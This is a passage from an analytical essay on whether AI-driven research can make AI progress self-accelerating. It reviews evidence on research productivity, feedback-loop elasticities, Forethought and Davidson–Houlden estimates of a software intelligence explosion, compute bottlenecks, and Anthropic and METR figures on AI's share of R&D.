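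Lu and colleagues found similar cycles in structural biology, after advances in electron microscopy and after AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold brought relatively few new nouns but a strong rise in active nouns. They suggest that it revived dormant research by revealing structures that earlier methods couldn't. This looks more like a standing-on-shoulders effect than exhaustion.

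#### Problems with the evidence

Counting new nouns is a crude way to count new ideas. "Covid" would count as a new idea in computer science, while "attention" and "diffusion", which name two of the most important recent methods, would not, because computer scientists already used both words. This is less of a concern because Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases instead of single nouns. But counting phrases doesn't distinguish important ideas from trivial ones either.

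The rise in concentration was measured across computer science as a whole. If AI papers share more vocabulary with each other than papers on networks or databases do, the growth of AI would raise the Gini coefficient even if AI research were as varied as before. Since 2022, researchers have also used language models to write abstracts, which may make the wording more alike. This can't explain why the rise began in 2017, but it could have contributed to the rise later.

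More seriously, Lu and colleagues' fitted curves can illustrate a cycle, but they can't reliably show that the cycles are getting shorter or that each decline is steeper than the last. Each of the three periods has its own curve, with six adjustable parameters. The middle period, from 2012 to 2017, contains at most six yearly counts, so its curve could match almost any series. The period after 2017 has only one or two more counts. The formula also allows for a decline at the end of each period but not for renewed growth.

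The evidence for the period since 2022 is weaker still, and Lu and colleagues call it "too thin for a definitive claim". The downturn may even result from how stable nouns are defined. Whether a noun is stable in 2024 depends on how many papers use it in 2025, but the database snapshot was taken in December 2025. If the database hadn't yet added all of that year's papers, too few nouns would count as stable in 2024, and the active stock would appear to fall.

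Some of the supporting evidence also needs careful reading. Lu and colleagues report that 54 per cent of the 918,862 moves between AI, systems and theory ended in AI. If equal numbers had moved into and out of AI, that share could not have exceeded half, so AI had a net inflow of at least 70,000 moves. They describe the typical person who moves into AI as mid-career and say the likelihood of moving peaks at age 31.8. But their regression measures age from a researcher's first publication, so the peak comes more than three decades into a career.

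They also report that peer reviewers' confidence fell by one point on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. However, the reviews from before 2021 all come from one conference, ICLR, and later years include many others, so some of the fall may reflect the change in conferences.

#### Why this gives no value of φ

Lu and colleagues don't measure performance, so even perfect data on nouns wouldn't give a value of φ. A field might have fewer active ideas because researchers have dropped the ones that didn't work, while performance rises faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since 2024, after several years of narrowing attention. This doesn't refute their argument, which is mainly about whether the field can produce its next breakthrough, but it shows that narrowing attention and fast progress can occur together, at least for a time.

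If narrowing does slow progress, the parameter it lowers depends on the mechanism. Researchers who crowd into one approach may duplicate one another's experiments, which lowers λ. If each success also destroys some of the variety that later advances need, that lowers φ. Conference rules or funding policies that favour popular topics would lower θ at any level of performance. The mechanism matters because spreading researchers across more approaches could reduce duplication quickly, while rebuilding lost expertise could take years.

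Lu and colleagues simulate a conference rule under which scientists who submit more papers also do more of the reviewing. Accepted papers then cluster around the tastes of the most prolific scientists. But the scoring formula weights a paper's distance from the reviewer's taste 7.5 times as heavily as its distance from the author's expertise, which stands in for the paper's quality. Lu and colleagues present the simulation only as an illustration. It shows that such a rule could narrow a field but doesn't show that one has.

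### Other explanations for falling research productivity

Some critics accept that research productivity has fallen by Bloom and colleagues' measure, but deny that this means ideas are harder to find. An article in the magazine Asterisk argues that markets are the problem. If plant breeders develop better seeds and farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate and the breeders look unproductive, even though they are as inventive as ever.

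The article draws on an earlier version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which tracks patents across all American firms over 45 years. In that version, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50 per cent since 1977, though the data are too variable to be sure of an increase. Breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled. The text of a breakthrough patent differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, which suggests that others built on it. The 2026 version still finds that patents per unit of research input are rising and that firms that increase their patenting faster also raise their productivity faster, but the growth that patents don't explain has declined.

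This is good evidence that American firms haven't become less productive at generating patents. Whether they still produce ideas as easily is less clear, because a firm can split one invention into several patents, and a constant number of patents per researcher is compatible with falling percentage growth. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* notes that research productivity can be measured in at least five ways, which don't move together.

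The market argument hardly applies to benchmarks. A laboratory can test a model as soon as it has trained it, whether or not anyone buys it, so weak competition or slow adoption by customers can't explain a fall in benchmark gains per researcher. The argument would matter if we measured progress in AI by its effect on the economy's productivity. Benchmark records could still lag behind the best available ideas if laboratories were slow to adopt one another's methods, particularly when those methods are secret.

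Research productivity can also fall because the people or companies doing the research get worse at it. *Nintil* examined this possibility for Moore's law, where Intel accounts for much of the research spending. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel increased its research budget 6.7-fold and its rival AMD only 2.4-fold, yet AMD later improved its processors much faster than Intel. But research productivity still fell when *Nintil* left out Intel and counted only the chipmaker TSMC and its equipment suppliers, whose effective number of researchers rose about eightfold in 20 years.

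A related explanation is that only the best researchers produce important ideas, so hiring more people adds little. This also applies to machine learning, where the number of papers at the five conferences Khanbayov and Kurban studied rose eightfold between 2017 and 2025. If many of the newcomers contribute less than established researchers did, estimates of φ based on author counts are too low.

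In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues question whether narrow cases can show anything about ideas in general. They point out that an economist a century ago might have studied vacuum tubes and missed the transistor. Old fields could run out of ideas while their tools make it easier to open new fields. This objection applies strongly to single benchmarks, and averaging many old benchmarks doesn't help if all of them are running out of room for improvement. It applies less to a series that keeps adding new tasks, like the Epoch Capabilities Index.

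Guzey and colleagues also argue that the method can be circular. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved instead of percentage growth because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. If researchers choose a scale on which progress looks steady, measured output of ideas stays roughly constant by design, so research productivity must fall whenever effort rises. Taking the exponential of a capability index to make its growth look steady carries the same risk.

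## When better models also do the research

In the idea production function, research effort comes from the people laboratories hire and the chips they buy. If models also write code and help design experiments, a better model adds research effort as well. φ leaves this out because it measures the effect of past progress with effort held fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues include the missing effect by distinguishing algorithmic efficiency, A, from the capability of the resulting models, C. Higher efficiency raises capability because the same training compute produces a better model, and a more capable model speeds up the search for further efficiency gains. With human staff and computing power held constant, the total elasticity of progress to efficiency is:

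total elasticity = φ + ε_P ε_C

Here ε_C is the percentage rise in capability when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and ε_P is the percentage rise in the rate of progress when capability rises by 1 per cent. Their product is the strength of the feedback loop that runs through the models.

Suppose φ is 0.4. Without the loop, each doubling of efficiency takes 52 per cent longer than the one before. If the loop adds 0.5, the total elasticity is 0.9 and each doubling takes only 7 per cent longer. If the loop adds 0.7, the total is 1.1 and each doubling takes 7 per cent less time. These differences compound, so if the first doubling takes a year, the eleventh takes two years if the total is 0.9 and six months if it is 1.1.

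There is an equivalent test that is easier to apply to data. Capability affects progress by raising research effort, so ε_P equals λε_R, where ε_R is the elasticity of research effort to capability. Progress accelerates by itself if:

φ + λ ε_R ε_C > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ, which is positive when φ is below one, gives:

r ε_R ε_C > 1

The first factor is the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ). This form doesn't require separate values of φ and λ, which growth data rarely provide. In the example, dividing the loop by 1 − φ gives 0.83 in the first case and 1.17 in the second.

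### The 15 and 9 per cent figures

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and set r at about one and ε_C at 6.5. The test then requires ε_R to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

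For comparison, they estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point. They assume that AI gave researchers no net help when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, because the evidence was mixed and one influential study found that AI slowed programmers down. Anthropic's models have gained 16 points since then, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, and in a later Anthropic survey, staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain multiplies productivity by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, with each point.

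The threshold depends strongly on the estimate of r. The table shows the threshold for the efficiency estimates from the previous language-model calculation. Converting exactly from logarithms gives 17 per cent when r is one, slightly above the paper's rounded 15.

| Efficiency gain per year | r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 52% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 20% |
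| 3 times | 1.0 | 17% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 14% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 8% |

With the highest efficiency estimate, a gain of 9 per cent a point would be enough for acceleration. But the fourfold gain is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, equivalent to only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Staff productivity is also only part of research effort. If staff account for a third of research costs and AI doesn't improve the other inputs, a fourfold gain in staff productivity would increase research effort by only 3 per cent a point.

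But recent gains may be larger than the average over all 16 points. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the latest gain would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9 per cent average is therefore a poor guide to the next model's effect.

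They also suggest estimating ε_R from spending. If a laboratory spends a share S of its research budget on running AI systems, ε_R is γS, where γ (gamma) is how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. They cite estimates that imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. For ε_R to reach 0.15, laboratories would have to spend half of their research budgets on running AI systems if γ is 0.3, and all of them if γ is 0.15. Laboratories don't publish this share, and the estimates of γ come from 2023, before coding agents existed. Still, these estimates make 9 per cent look high, because it would imply that AI systems already take up 29 to 58 per cent of research spending.

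The choice of index units, at least, doesn't matter, because larger units raise ε_R and lower ε_C in the same proportion.

### If AI systems did all the research

The calibration concerns research in which people still do much of the work. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems did all the research and computing power stopped growing.

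They begin with a simple model in which one AI system writes one paper a month and two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the three doublings instead require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, at least in percentage terms, because each doubling takes more papers than the last.

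In this model, research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, so the loop adds λ to the total elasticity. When λ is one, the total is 1 + φ, which exceeds one whenever φ is positive. The slowing case has φ = −0.6, and the accelerating case has φ = 0.4. A standing-on-shoulders effect too weak to sustain exponential growth with human researchers would therefore be enough to accelerate progress with automated ones.

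Research also needs computing power for experiments. Forethought starts from estimates of r for computer vision and other software, most of them above 1. It raises them to between 1 and 4 because they leave out new capabilities and improvements made after pretraining, then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Acceleration is plausible over much of this range, but a slowdown is also plausible.

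Davidson and Houlden (2025) make the adjustments one at a time in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They measure software by how much research it can do, so an improvement counts as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the model. Their r counts only the contribution of AI labour and already includes the feedback from better software to research, so progress accelerates when r exceeds one.

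| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware for which to invent new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Their median values correspond to a φ of 0.75, a λ of 0.6 and equal weights on labour and computing power. The total elasticity is therefore 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.05, so each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last.

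Small changes in the adjustments reverse the result. For the second row, Davidson and Houlden choose a factor of two as a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. With 1.7, the final r would be almost exactly 1. The allowance for computing power also looks small. If computing power and labour have equal weights and had been growing equally fast, holding computing power constant should halve r from 4 to 2, which would make the final value about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by less because the models that researchers experiment on had also been growing, so laboratories could not run many more experiments at close to full size.

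Davidson and Houlden give r a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60 per cent. They also see a chance of about 60 per cent that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate from software and computing power together, and they attribute half of that rate to software.

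The three-year forecast depends mostly on the sudden addition of AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden assume that every human researcher would be replaced by 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Their median estimate is that this would make software progress eight times as fast. If that pace stayed constant, one year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. A large jump in speed is therefore possible even if the total elasticity is below one. Ten years of progress in one would usually require sustained acceleration as well.

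They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and place little faith in its exact numbers.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

Running more AI researchers on the same chips doesn't provide more compute for their experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's model, which weights labour and compute equally, more labour can partly make up for the lack of compute. If labour and compute are strong complements, as in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, the loop eventually adds nothing, and acceleration again depends on φ alone.

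Forethought replies that experiments need less compute with better algorithms, so the same chips can run more of them. This works if researchers keep experimenting on models of the same capability. If they need to test ideas on models close to the frontier, the advantage disappears because better algorithms raise the effective size of experiments and of frontier models equally, as Whitfill and Wu note.

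AI researchers might also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Some improvements, such as better prompts or tools for an existing model, need few large experiments. Davidson and Houlden also cite interviews in which AI researchers estimated that having a tenth of their computing power would slow them down by only 40 per cent. That implies an elasticity of progress to computing power of about 0.2, too low for computing power to be a severe bottleneck. However, the researchers were guessing about a situation they had not experienced, and losing computing power differs from adding 900 times as much labour while computing power stays fixed.

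Training new models also takes time, often several months. Forethought suggests using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. When Davidson and Houlden included this trade-off in their model, their forecasts changed by no more than two percentage points.

The supply of chips may also grow. Cunningham and colleagues describe another loop, in which more capable models earn more revenue and companies spend it on computing power. They expect this loop to work more slowly than the research loop, and note that laboratories still fund most of their spending with outside investment.

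### Running out of improvements

The total elasticity can also fall because φ falls. Software can't improve forever on the same hardware, so returns must eventually diminish more steeply. Forethought sees no reason to expect the limit to lie just above human ability, because humans are only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become between a million and ten quadrillion (10^16) times as efficient after AI takes over research. They base part of the estimate on a comparison between the computation needed to train an AI that can do the research and a rough figure for what a human brain uses over 30 years of learning. For the rest, they list ways to improve on the brain, such as better teaching material, and guess how much each would help. They call the distance to the limit on efficiency a massive uncertainty.

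In their model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops below one after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit. In the median case, progress therefore accelerates at first, then slows down long before software reaches its limit.

Returns might fall sooner if computing power stops growing, since some past algorithms work best in large training runs. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have favoured such algorithms because their budgets were growing, and that automated researchers with fixed budgets could look for algorithms that suit smaller runs.

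They also cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent speed-up, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so the point where it levels off is uncertain.

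### Speeding up only part of the work

AI may improve some parts of research and leave others almost unchanged. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI cuts one of them to 0.5 units, the total falls from 100 to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent, but after the cut the gain is only 0.01 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates until the unimproved part uses most of the computing power.

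Some parts of the work may also have little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, even perfect code can only make the program twice as fast. AI is most likely to help where it can check results quickly, as when making existing code faster. Finding out whether a new model design will work at full size takes much longer.

How scientists use AI gives some idea of which work it can help with. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, Anthropic classified 78,000 research sessions in Claude Code and 129,000 in its other Claude products from August and September 2026. Outside Claude Code, analysis made up 34 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 per cent of researchers' working time. The equivalent figures were 32 and 16 per cent for writing, 12 and 29 per cent for gathering data, and 4 and 7 per cent for generating ideas. In Claude Code, analysis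 made up 48 per cent of sessions. The sessions cover all sciences, and computer science accounted for only 33 per cent of those in Claude Code and 12 per cent of the rest, so the proportions may differ in AI laboratories. They also measure how often scientists use Claude for each task, not how much time it saves.

Rapid progress in AI research might not bring equal progress elsewhere. A system could become very good at optimising code and passing benchmarks without learning to handle tasks whose results are hard to check. Efficiency gains could then accelerate while the abilities that matter to most of the economy kept improving at their previous pace.

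### What laboratories report

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's most direct estimate of AI's share in its research. The figure is for August 2026. In February the share was under 1 per cent, according to Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development. "Leads" means that Claude directs the work under human supervision. Anthropic chose this definition and used its own models to rate the work, so another laboratory could reach a very different figure from similar records.

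The share of tasks Claude leads isn't an elasticity either. Claude could lead a quarter of them because they are easy to hand over, even if they contribute little to progress. Cunningham and colleagues report other company figures with the same limitation. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In a company test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This comes closer to measuring research ability, but it doesn't show how much faster the research went.

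METR published a more independent estimate on 5 November 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9-fold. METR found that growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research, though it considers that share very uncertain.

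In informal staff polls, some employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. This is compatible with an overall 1.9-fold speed-up if AI accelerates about half of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged. Self-reported gains are therefore a poor substitute for research effort in the test for acceleration.

A faster pace doesn't by itself put the total elasticity above one, because staff and computing power grew too. If g_X is the growth rate of these outside inputs, the equation for the growth rate of g gives:

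total elasticity = 1 + (growth rate of g − λ g_X) / g_A

Suppose outside inputs tripled over the year, efficiency had been tripling each year before the speed-up, and its growth rate then rose by the factor METR reports for capability. This gives the following rough values:

| Speed-up over one year | Total elasticity if λ is 0.5 | Total elasticity if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 0.8 | 0.3 |
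| 1.9-fold | 1.06 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold | 1.25 | 1.0 |

METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with a total elasticity above or below one. If half of the earlier progress came from larger training runs, and these kept growing at the same rate, efficiency must have improved 2.8 times as fast as before for capability to improve 1.9 times as fast. The values in the middle row would then be about 1.2 and 1.0. But laboratories have begun running far more AI systems for research. Some of the gain that METR attributes to AI may come from this extra computing power rather than better models, in which case the values in the table are too high.

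METR's index also favours tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the speed-up, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine these problems closely, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.
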